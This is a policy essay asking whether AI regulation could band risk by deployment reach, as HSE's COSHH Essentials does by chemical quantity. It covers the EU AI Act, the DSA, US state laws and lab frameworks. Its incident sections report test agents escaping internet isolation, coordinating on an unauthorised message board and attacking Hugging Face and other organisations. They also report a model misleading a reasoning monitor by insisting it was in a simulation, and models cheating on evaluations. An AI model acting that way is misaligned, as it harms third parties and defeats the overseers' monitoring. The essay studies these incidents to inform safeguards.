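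Cox's objection also matters less for a scheme whose main purpose isn't to rank risks. An employer who assesses one task wants to know whether a given control is enough, and that doesn't depend on how the task ranks against others. Ranking matters when a firm has several tasks to fix and money for only one. In the example, an owner who started with the task that needs the higher control approach would enclose the second task and leave the first for later.

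### The defence of a rough answer

The sharpest exchange over the scheme came before any of these tests, when the exposure researcher Hans Kromhout objected that HSE had released it without proper evaluation and that it gave advice on controls without anyone measuring the air. He said exposure over an eight-hour shift varied by between threefold and 4,000-fold, with differences between places, workers and groups of workers. He argued that saving the cost of measurement was "penny wise but pound foolish".

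Topping replied for HSE that Kromhout was ignoring how many firms handle chemicals and how little many of them know. Monitoring on the scale Kromhout wanted would cost an "astronomical" amount, and Britain did not have the people to do it. Topping added that the scheme erred on the side of caution, that experts from the British Occupational Hygiene Society had reviewed it, and that nobody had complained that the controls were too strict. Zalk and Nelson point out that this reply did not address the variability itself, or whether firms that used the scheme had installed the controls and got the protection they expected.

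Topping's point about the alternative is well supported, since HSE's survey had shown that few small firms monitored the air and most managers relied on common sense. A tenfold error is easier to accept if the alternative is no risk assessment at all. Kromhout's own figures also weaken the case for measurement as most firms would practise it. If exposure varies that much, an employer who sampled on a single day could be as wrong as one who used a band.

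The evidence for the claim of caution is less consistent. The toluene target, the Korean results and the share of degreasing tanks that met the target without extraction all support it. But a cautious choice of control does not help if the extractor does not work. Users of the scheme seem to have recognised this to some extent. In HSE's telephone survey of people who had bought the paper pack, 67% reported checking that their existing controls worked and 36% reported changing them, but nobody visited to assess the quality of the checks.

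Lee and colleagues cite other defenders who argue that COSHH Essentials is an integrated tool, so testing the exposure bands alone is unfair. A prediction that is too high may do no harm if the guidance sheet still leads to sensible equipment. Lee and colleagues accept this but still see value in testing the parts. They are right, since the other bands don't help an employer who buys the wrong equipment because of one bad band.

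The scheme's last safeguard is CA4, which sends tasks it cannot handle to a specialist. This worked well at the paint factory, where two occupational hygienists on the staff already sampled the air every year and chose the respirators, so the factory was following the advice before anyone ran the assessment. A workshop of six people has to find a specialist and pay for the visit, even if it turns out that nothing needs to change. Kromhout also suggested that tools like this one may have contributed to the collapse of full-time training for hygienists in Britain by reducing demand for their skills. If he was right, the scheme was helping to reduce the supply of experts needed for its hardest cases.

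Kromhout recommended the scheme for initial screening, with measurement to follow. Jones and Nicas asked, more modestly, that HSE give employers the target ranges and explain how to test whether a control performs well enough. A printer who knew that the air around the weighing bench should contain no more than 1 mg/m³ of pigment could have that air sampled and discover a failing extractor, which choosing a band would not reveal.

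## Do AI laws and company safety frameworks already take reach into account?

AI laws and company frameworks consider reach, but seldom as HSE's matrix uses exposure. Most duties on developers of advanced AI depend on what a model can do, or on how much computation went into training it, which lawmakers treat as a rough guide to ability. The number of users is usually one factor in a wider assessment, and limited access is often a safeguard. The clearest exception is the European Union's law on online platforms and search engines, which uses the number of users to decide which services face its strictest duties. In August 2026 the European Commission applied that count to ChatGPT.

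### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), mentions reach. As reproduced with *Article 51*, it covers risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models and that significantly affect the EU market, either "due to their reach" or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. High-impact capabilities are necessary in both cases, so on a strict reading a widely used model without them cannot pose a systemic risk.

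Article 51 provides two routes into the systemic-risk class. One is for a model to have high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). A developer can work out this figure before anyone uses the model, and it doesn't change with the number of users.

The other route is a decision by the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Annex XIII lists the criteria. Most describe the model itself, such as its size and training data, but two concern users. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, quote both:

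- whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach, which the law presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU
- the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure

Passing 10²⁵ operations puts a model in the systemic-risk class unless its provider can rebut the presumption. But a model with more than 10,000 business users has met only one criterion, and the Commission must still consider the others before deciding whether to classify it. A two-person consultancy and a messaging service with 50 million customers would also each count as one business user.

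The EU AI Act's recitals, which explain the law but do not create duties, give reach more weight. According to Recital 110, systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. Under Recital 111, a model presents systemic risk if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact due to its reach. The recitals also allow for thresholds based on how a provider puts a model on the market or how many users it may affect.

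Röttger and colleagues conclude that a reach criterion is legally feasible. Recital 111 supports this conclusion, but the binding definition still requires high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a popular model without them could reasonably argue against classification.

Officials have given more attention to compute. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority and gave the criteria for systemic risk lower priority. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The EU AI Act was amended in July 2026, but whether the amendments affect Article 51 is unconfirmed.

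Even if the Commission used both routes fully, the result would differ from HSE's matrix, where lower exposure can offset a higher hazard. Under Article 51, a model can qualify on capability alone, however low its reach. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations is above the compute threshold whether it has five business customers or 5,000. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and sold to 9,000 business users falls just short of the thresholds for both presumptions.

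### What the Code of Practice does with users and access

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that providers can follow to meet these duties and demonstrate compliance with the Act. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers whose models are in the systemic-risk class, so any use the chapter makes of reach applies only to models already in that class.

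Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, bring in reach and access at several stages:

| Stage | How reach or access comes in |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Possible sources of risk include the release strategy, the model's tools, and the numbers of business users and end-users |
| Timing light tests | Changes in user access or affordances can be trigger points |
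| Defining risk tiers | Capabilities define the tiers, and providers may add other measures |
| Choosing safeguards | Safeguards must suit the release and distribution strategy |
| Updating the risk report | A material change in how people use the model, or in its tools, can require an update |

*Affordances* are the things an AI system can use in a given setting, such as tools, internet access and credentials. The Code lists them separately from capabilities because the same model can do more damage when it controls a computer than when it can only answer questions. The Code's count of end-users includes people who use other companies' products built on the model, so the messaging service with 50 million customers would no longer count as one user.

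Under the Code, a provider defines tiers for each systemic risk using measurable levels of capability, including at least one tier that its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. The provider may also use other measures, such as risk estimates, to define the tiers, but it can follow the Code with tiers that depend entirely on what the model can do.

Suppose a chatbot grows from one million users to 100 million without any change to the model. The provider may have to update its risk report because the model's use has changed materially, and may decide that it needs better safeguards. But the Code does not set a number of users at which growth becomes material or requires a particular safeguard. In HSE's published table, by contrast, going from litres to cubic metres of a medium-volatility group C liquid changes the control from containment to specialist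 advice.

The Code's list of characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk includes "reach-dependent", meaning that the risk increases with the model's reach. The list also includes "asymmetric impact", meaning that a small number of people or events can cause disproportionate harm. Many risks could have both characteristics, but the first concerns how many people have access, and the second concerns whether any of them is dangerous.

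All providers in the class have to consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The number of users matters most obviously for manipulation, because the Code's description of it includes targeting large populations. But that description also includes targeting a few high-stakes decision-makers.

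Limiting access can also be a safeguard. The Code's examples include giving access only to vetted users at first, widening it gradually as monitoring results come in, and delaying publication of the model's parameters. If a provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must take appropriate measures before going ahead, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. Access is therefore both part of the exposure and one of the controls. In the chemical scheme, the job usually determines the amount used, and the firm then looks up the control, although it can also reduce the amount.

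Publishing a model's weights, the parameters that anyone can then download, removes a duty even though it is the widest form of release. Providers must protect a model's parameters from theft until they publish or securely delete them. They are also exempt from the security commitment if their model is less capable than one that is already public. There is little point in guarding a file that anyone can download, but the provider still has to choose safety measures that suit an open release.

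### Forty-five million users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) uses reach much more directly. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, whether or not the service uses AI.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine", making it the first AI chatbot in this class (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reports that it had 159 million monthly users over the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

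OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the company must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, users' well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that OpenAI will also face independent audits and must give researchers access to data.

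Besides having enough users, the service had to be an online platform or a search engine. ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who argued for this classification in 2023, explain that the 159.1 million users are those of the search function, who are only part of ChatGPT's European audience. Ordinary conversations do not necessarily involve a web search, and it is unclear whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately.

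They suggest that OpenAI may have to assess the rest of ChatGPT anyway, as a system related to the search engine. If that argument fails, the strictest duties could leave out much of what people do with ChatGPT. A chatbot with as many users but no web search might have avoided designation.

The DSA also makes more limited use of the user count than HSE makes of an exposure band. A company whose service passes 45 million users has to assess its own risks and choose suitable measures, under closer supervision, but the threshold does not trigger a specific control, such as an age check or a limit on certain answers. Services with 46 million and 300 million users are in the same class, although the larger one may have to do more once it has assessed its risks.

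Counting users is a sensible way for regulators to decide where to look first, just as counting workers is for a safety adviser who has time for only one workshop. Regulators have limited time, and a mistake in a service with 159 million users can affect a lot of people. But they still need other evidence to judge how strict the safeguards should be.

### Compute and revenue in American state laws

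California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds.

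Neither figure counts users, but revenue is loosely related to reach. At $20 a month, a company would need about 2.1 million subscribers to earn $500 million a year. But a free chatbot may have tens of millions of users and earn very little, and a company that publishes open weights may earn nothing from the people who download them. A large firm may also earn more than $500 million from products unrelated to AI.

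Revenue makes more sense as a measure of whether a company can afford the paperwork. A small developer might struggle to produce documents that a large one could assign to a specialist team, but its model could be just as dangerous.

California's law also covers some risks from models that the public cannot use. Large developers have to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A scheme that measured reach only by counting customers would put a model with no customers in its lowest band, even if the company's staff had given it extensive access to computers and data.

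### Thresholds in company frameworks

Developers' frameworks start from *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, before it has outside users. The Critical threshold resembles hazard group E in COSHH Essentials, where a task goes to a specialist however little of the substance it uses.

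Below the Critical level, access matters more. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists restricting a model to trusted users as a possible safeguard against misuse. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, since rewritten, allowed for giving trusted users a version with weaker safeguards. A safety researcher, for example, might need answers that the public version would refuse.

This is closer to the trade-off in HSE's matrix, because less exposure can justify a weaker control. But here exposure is lower because the company knows who the users are, so a thousand vetted researchers might get weaker safeguards than a hundred anonymous customers.

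Google DeepMind comes closest to using the scale of deployment as a trigger. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before external launch. In September 2025 the company extended this requirement to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research. A company-wide rollout can therefore need a safety case when a small internal trial of the same model does not. But "large-scale" is a matter of judgement, with no bands comparable to HSE's grams, kilograms and tonnes.

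### Proposals with more than one axis

The idea of separating hazard from exposure in AI is not new. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika borrowed a formula from the study of disasters:

Risk ≈ hazard × exposure × vulnerability

In an earthquake, the shaking is the hazard, the people and buildings in the affected area are the exposure, and weak construction is a vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika used the formula to organise AI safety research by which factor a project might improve. For example, aligning a system with human intentions reduces the hazard, and making it robust reduces vulnerability. They did not attach bands, user counts or a table of safeguards to the formula.

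Röttger and colleagues offer something more practical, a measure of reach that a regulator could use. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who unknowingly reads an article the chatbot wrote. If indirect contact counted, the major models would reach almost every internet user.

They propose that providers report monthly how many people send more than a set number of requests to each model. For websites that do not require registration, providers would count IP addresses instead. Companies that access the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software communicate with another, would report how many users their own products have.

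Suppose a developer's chatbot has three million users, and 5,000 customers use the same model through an API. One of those customers is a company whose app has two million users. The developer can see 3,005,000 users, but the total rises to 5,005,000 when the company reports its app's users. This total counts both the company and its users, a small duplication that Röttger and colleagues consider negligible.

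The regulator would need two thresholds:

| Threshold | Plausible level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Users of all models that one provider offers | Thousands | The provider starts reporting |
| Users of one model across all providers | Millions | Reach becomes relevant to the model's systemic risk |

Röttger and colleagues expect the reporting threshold to cover hundreds of providers. They do not set a number for either threshold because nobody has good data on how many Europeans use each model. They propose starting the reporting several months before setting them. They reject public substitutes such as download counts, which measure popularity and cannot show how many people use a model in a given month. People who run a downloaded model only for themselves would not count.

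In this proposal, Röttger and colleagues focus on bias, a danger that most capability thresholds don't address. A chatbot that consistently presents a political question from one side may hardly influence any single user, but small effects on millions of people could shift public opinion. A model doesn't need to be especially capable to do this. They consider it implausible that reach alone would cause a catastrophe, but think less severe harms from wide use are almost certainly happening already.

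For that reason, they treat reach as a separate reason to regulate a model, alongside capability. They do not propose a grid in which more users would mean stronger safeguards for the same level of dangerous ability. They also leave out risks that depend on where a model is used, such as in a hospital or a power grid, where a system with few users could still do serious harm.

They also acknowledge drawbacks to their approach. A criterion based only on reach would cover widely used but less capable models, which could increase the burden on providers and draw attention away from the most dangerous models. Regulators would need expertise in social effects such as bias as well as in weapons and cyberattacks.

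Neither Hendrycks and Mazeika nor Röttger and colleagues provide an AI version of HSE's matrix, which would assign a safeguard to each combination of capability band and reach band. A provider could try to build one under the existing Code of Practice, which allows risk tiers to include other suitable metrics in addition to capability. The provider would have to justify how each combination of capability and reach leads to an acceptable level of risk.

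## Could deployment reach do for AI what quantity and dustiness do for chemicals?

Deployment reach could do part of the job. When a harm adds up across many people, such as a slanted answer that millions of users read, the number of users works much as the amount of a chemical does. The comparison is weaker for cyberattacks and other harms that a single user or test run can cause. For those, what the system can act on matters more than how many people use it.

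### Matching the parts

Each part of COSHH Essentials has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Chemical scheme | AI counterpart | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| H-statements | Results of capability evaluations, which test what a system can do | Developers mostly choose their own tests and cut-offs |
| Amount | Users, or copies running at once | A system can have many of one and few of the other |
| Dustiness or volatility | How easily the system spreads or acts beyond its setting | Tools and permissions can change in minutes |
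| Control approaches | Safeguards, from usage rules to isolation and outside assessment | Nobody has agreed how much protection each one gives |

An H-statement is based on a legal cut-off, and any buyer of the chemical can read it. Capability evaluations are easier to dispute. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to unpublished data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

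Outsiders would struggle to settle the question themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A small firm can look up a chemical's label, though the label can also be wrong.

The counterpart of dustiness depends on the harm. For cyberattacks, a model that can only return text resembles a hard pellet. An *agent*, a system that uses tools to carry out many steps by itself, resembles a fine powder if it has internet access and passwords. HSE caps low-dustiness solids at EP2, but a similar cap for text-only models would make no sense for manipulation, because a chatbot can mislead people with text alone.

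The COSHH controls would have loose counterparts in AI. General ventilation would correspond to usage rules and training the model to refuse harmful requests. Engineering control would correspond to filters and live monitoring, which intercept harm near its source. Containment would correspond to isolating the model from the internet, and the specialists of CA4 to outside assessors.

### The argument for a reach axis

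A developer could use reach as HSE uses exposure if five premises held:

1. Harm grows with reach.
2. Exposure occurs through deployment.
3. Assessors can judge hazard and exposure separately.
4. Developers know a system's reach in advance and can reduce it.
5. Hazard, reach and safeguards share a scale.

### Does harm grow with reach?

Suppose a chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer to one tax question in 10,000. It would give about 100 such answers in a million questions, and about 10,000 in 100 million. A widely used model may also repeat the same mistake until its developer fixes it, whereas human advisers tend to make different mistakes from one another.

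With persuasion, the harm can grow faster than the number of users. If a slanted chatbot changes the vote of one user in 1,000, it changes 10 votes among 10,000 users and 50,000 votes among 50 million. Ten votes rarely matter in a national election, but 50,000 could decide a close one. Röttger and colleagues had this kind of harm in mind when they proposed a reach criterion.

It also partly answers the objection that a headcount measures the group and not each person's dose. In an election, the harm falls on the group, so its size is relevant. The objection still applies to emotional dependence on a chatbot. More users mean more people at risk, but each person's risk probably depends more on how many hours a day they spend with the chatbot. A scheme to protect individuals would need to measure those hours.

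Headcount is less useful when one malicious user is enough. Suppose that one user in a million is willing and able to use a system for a serious attack, and that such people are no more likely than anyone else to seek access:

| Users | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 100 million | 100 | almost 100% |

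Reach makes a large difference at the top of this table. Further down, going from 10 million users to 100 million hardly changes the chance of at least one attack, although it could mean ten times as many attacks. If the first attack would be a catastrophe, the extra users add little to the risk.

Who the users are can matter as much as how many there are. If vetting reduced the share of attackers to one in 100 million, 10 million vetted users would carry the same risk as 100,000 anonymous ones, about a 10% chance of including at least one attacker. It is also optimistic to assume that attackers are no keener than other people to get access. Someone planning an attack will look for a capable system, so even a small release may attract attackers.

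Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyber operations, surveillance, scams and biological misuse. These cases involve particular groups who set out to misuse the model, so the number of ordinary users would be a poor guide to the danger. However, the report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, and it does not show how misuse would change if the company had half as many customers.

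### The 2026 test incidents

Several AI systems harmed or tried to harm outside organisations in 2026 while their developers or a government institute were still testing them. The tests measured how well the systems could attack computers, so the testers had switched off some of the safeguards that protect the public.

In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI's agents got around controls that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company had never intended to release. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

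Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the report that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators did not examine the extent of the security breach, so OpenAI's own report is the main source for the damage listed below.

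OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth incident, from January. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

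Days after the OpenAI disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had its own incident. In 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The attempts failed and the institute knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026).

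| Tester | Model | Date | Consequences outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal research model, with some involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data and some credentials |
| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Unauthorised access to third-party systems |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 or later | Access to a company database with several hundred rows of live data |
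| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | Fifteen outside systems ran harmful software, and the model entered a security company's systems |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | April 2026 or later | The model broke into one company's application |
| UK AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 to 28 July 2026 | Unsuccessful attempts against real people and organisations |

These may not be isolated cases. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing in November 2026 and called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says the figure comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents during tests, so it is not a count of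 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims.

### Exposure without deployment

The incidents show that exposure can occur without deployment, at least if deployment means giving people access. OpenAI's research model affected Hugging Face even though the model had no outside users. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. A count of outside users would have put Sol in a higher exposure band than the research model, which did most of the damage.

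Defenders of a reach axis could reply that HSE counts the amount of a substance in use, not the number of customers, and that a laboratory testing a solvent has to control it just as a paint shop does. The equivalent for AI would be the number of copies running, including those the developer runs internally. That measure would have put OpenAI's 1,200 agents in a fairly high band.

But the number of copies does not explain the incidents at Anthropic. Each involved one copy working alone, and one run of Mythos 5 affected 15 outside systems. In every case, the copy had an internet connection that it should not have had.

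A better reply is that HSE's matrix predicts exposure first and adds containment afterwards. Assessors should follow the same order when testing AI. If an agent's job is to break into computers, they should give it a high exposure band even inside an isolated test environment, because the isolation is the control. Also lowering the band because of the isolation would count its benefit twice, and assessors would discover the mistake only when the isolation failed.

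The premise therefore survives if deployment includes every place where the system runs. That is much broader than the reach in the EU's rules.

### Can assessors separate hazard from exposure?

A thousand drums of toluene have the same H-statements as one drum, so HSE can leave the amount to the exposure band.

With AI, the number of copies can change what a system is able to do. OpenAI found that its agents pooled their work and computing power across separate tests, which gave them abilities well beyond those of any one agent. If a lab tested one copy and then ran a thousand, the exposure band would rise, and the hazard band based on that test would be wrong.

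Tools cause the same difficulty. HSE's formula for solids is CA = H + EP − 3, so a task in hazard group B (H = 2) and EP2 needs only CA1. Suppose an AI scheme used the same formula, and a developer connected a system in the second band on both axes to the internet. The result would be CA2 if only the exposure band rose by one, but CA3 if the hazard band did too.

The connection lets the system reach outside computers, which makes it better at attacking them and also exposes them to attack. It is hard to say whether an assessor who raises both the hazard band and the exposure band would be recording two changes or counting one change twice.

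One solution is to assess the whole system, including its tools, permissions and number of copies, and repeat the assessment when any of these changes. Similarly, an employer who heats a solvent has to grade its volatility again. Repeating the assessment is demanding but possible for a service that the developer hosts.

Deployment reach doesn't work for this purpose if other people can change the model. Further training can add abilities or stop the model from refusing requests, and a developer that publishes a model's weights won't see most of the modified versions. COSHH Essentials has a similar problem with welding fume, which no supplier has classified.

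### Knowing and reducing reach

A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can decide the model's reach, as a firm decides the size of a batch. It can start with 1,000 accounts, limit use, refuse new customers until it has better safeguards, and withdraw access. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of its research model, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of a problem.

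Even so, a developer's records may not show who is using a model or what it has reached. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions that unauthorised users accessed Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites, and that outside researchers were the ones uncovering such cases. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which the company identified only in August.

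Exposure bands for chemicals describe planned use. HSE expects an employer to know whether a task uses grams or tonnes, not to predict a spill. Planned reach is still useful if a scheme treats it as a minimum, but the incidents show that developers also need monitoring to detect when a system reaches further than planned. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, had they been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

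The premise fails completely for open weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model after the developer deletes its own copy. A firm that learns its solvent belongs in a stricter hazard group can at least stop using it, but a developer that finds a new danger in its model cannot recall the downloaded copies.

A scheme could deal with this by placing open weights in the top exposure band from the first day, even if only ten people download them. Harmless models could still be released. In HSE's matrix, a group A substance in EP4 needs only engineering control, and a weak model with open weights could likewise get a modest requirement.

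For a more dangerous open-weight model, the matrix might require safeguards that the developer can't apply. The developer can't monitor how people use their own copies or cut off those who misuse them, and users may remove any filters that come with the model. A chemical firm can install a hood or enclose the process at any scale, but the developer's only dependable control is to withhold the weights. It must decide whether to do that before it knows what users will add.

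Restricting one model also does less good if other models can do the same things. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its agents soon. Its limits on access would still reduce the danger from its own models, but they would have less effect on the total danger from AI.

### No equivalent of mg/m³

HSE can add its bands because concentration in air connects all the parts of its matrix. AI has no such common unit.

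There are many measurements of AI risk, but they can't be converted into one another. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes a risk tracker with 17 indicators. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch story, gives results for two of them. The models cheated on tests at rates from 0.8% to 62.8%, and attackers who hid malicious instructions in a model's input succeeded between 2.3% and 94.3% of the time. Both are percentages, but nobody knows how large an increase in cheating would be as dangerous as a one-point increase in successful attacks.

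For a single, frequent kind of failure, a developer could base a scale on the expected number of failures. Suppose a service holds 10 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 contains a dangerous medical error, which makes 100 errors a day. If the service grows tenfold, the number rises to 1,000, and a filter that catches 90% of the errors brings it back to 100. The stronger safeguard offsets the greater reach, just as stronger controls offset greater quantity or dustiness in HSE's matrix.

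This works because the developer can count the errors and test the filter. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no cases to count, and an estimate of one in a billion conversations might be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Averages also hide differences in severity, since there is no obvious way to equate ten thousand wrong tax bills with one epidemic.

Some safeguards do have measured effects. OpenAI found in one of its own tests that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. This happens to match the hundredfold reduction HSE assumes for containment. But OpenAI designed the test after the incident and around a specific kind of cybersecurity task, so a regulator could not use the result to judge how well the same setup stops a fraudster or a determined attacker.

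The strength of a safeguard can also depend on the model. In September, Anthropic reported how several of its monitors would have handled the three incidents it had first disclosed:

| Safeguard | Incidents it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Filters for dangerous cyber activity | 3 of 3 |
| Filters for dangerous autonomous actions | 2 of 3 |
| Later review of the model's written reasoning | 2 of 3 |

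The review of written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case, in which the monitor accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were a simulation. An extractor hood can have a fixed protection factor because dust doesn't try to evade it. If more capable models are better at getting past their safeguards, the tenfold protection measured on today's model may not hold for the next one, and a matrix with a fixed factor for each control would be wrong for the models that most need controls.

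### Grading access instead of counting users

Many of these problems come from counting heads. An alternative is to grade reach by the kind of access people have and by the system's affordances. A first attempt might look like this:

- an isolated model that returns text to a few staff
- a hosted model for vetted users
- a hosted model that anyone can use
- a hosted agent with internet access and credentials
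- open weights

The 2026 incidents support this approach. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that UK AISI's tests were connected to the internet deliberately. A grade for internet access would have marked those tests as high exposure, although hardly anyone was using the models.

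The incident rates also suggest that something other than the number of runs matters most. Anthropic's first review found that six of 141,006 runs had led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The comparison is very rough, because the models and tasks differed, many of Anthropic's runs may never have reached the internet, and UK AISI counted unsuccessful attempts. Still, the rates differ almost 2,000-fold.

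The order of the grades is debatable. An open-weight model that only writes text may be less able to attack a computer than a hosted agent with a company's passwords, but much harder to withdraw. There is also no reason to think that each step multiplies exposure by ten. And because tools also affect what a system can do, assessors would need a rule that assigns each tool to one axis.

Developers may also get the grade wrong. For example, Anthropic's records would have described its test models as having no internet access. Employers using HSE's scheme can misjudge dustiness too, but they can see the powder. For AI, assessors would have to check a system's connections directly and give it the higher grade unless they could confirm it was isolated.

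The number of users would still help in grading harms such as bias. Two public chatbots with the same tools belong in the same grade, but one with 100 million users can spread a political bias much further than one with 10,000. A scheme could set exposure bands by access and affordances for attacks and loss of control, and by number of users for bias and repeated errors. It would then need at least two matrices, because no single exposure band would suit both kinds of harm.

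### Are the gravest capabilities like group E?

HSE sends every task with a group E substance to a specialist, whether it involves a gram or ten tonnes. Some AI capabilities might deserve the same treatment. A model that could run a large cyberattack by itself would need expert attention before it had any users. OpenAI already requires safeguards during development for models that reach its Critical threshold.

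OpenAI's response to the July incident goes further in this direction. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools. For its most capable class, which may have critical cyber abilities, the requirement also covers all other use with tools. Neither rule depends on the number of users, but both still depend on one aspect of exposure, which is whether the model is working with tools.

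Models can also have large effects when used only inside the company that develops them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and the models responsible have not been released. Faster research is not a harm in itself, and people still direct it. But if it produced a dangerous model before safeguards were ready, nobody could have predicted the danger from the number of outside users.

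The comparison with group E is imperfect. HSE ignores the amount of a group E chemical because it knows of no reliable safe level, whereas a small exposure to a dangerous AI system may be safe if it stays small. For example, a model on a disconnected computer that answers a few questions for trained staff cannot reach a power grid. But assessors may be wrong about the isolation, as Anthropic was, or the system may find a way around it, as OpenAI's agents did.

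Exposure should therefore still influence the specialist's advice, even if it no longer determines whether to call one. HSE already takes exposure into account when it recommends respirators for group E. An AI specialist could accept light restrictions for an isolated model and require much stricter ones before the model gets credentials or internet access.

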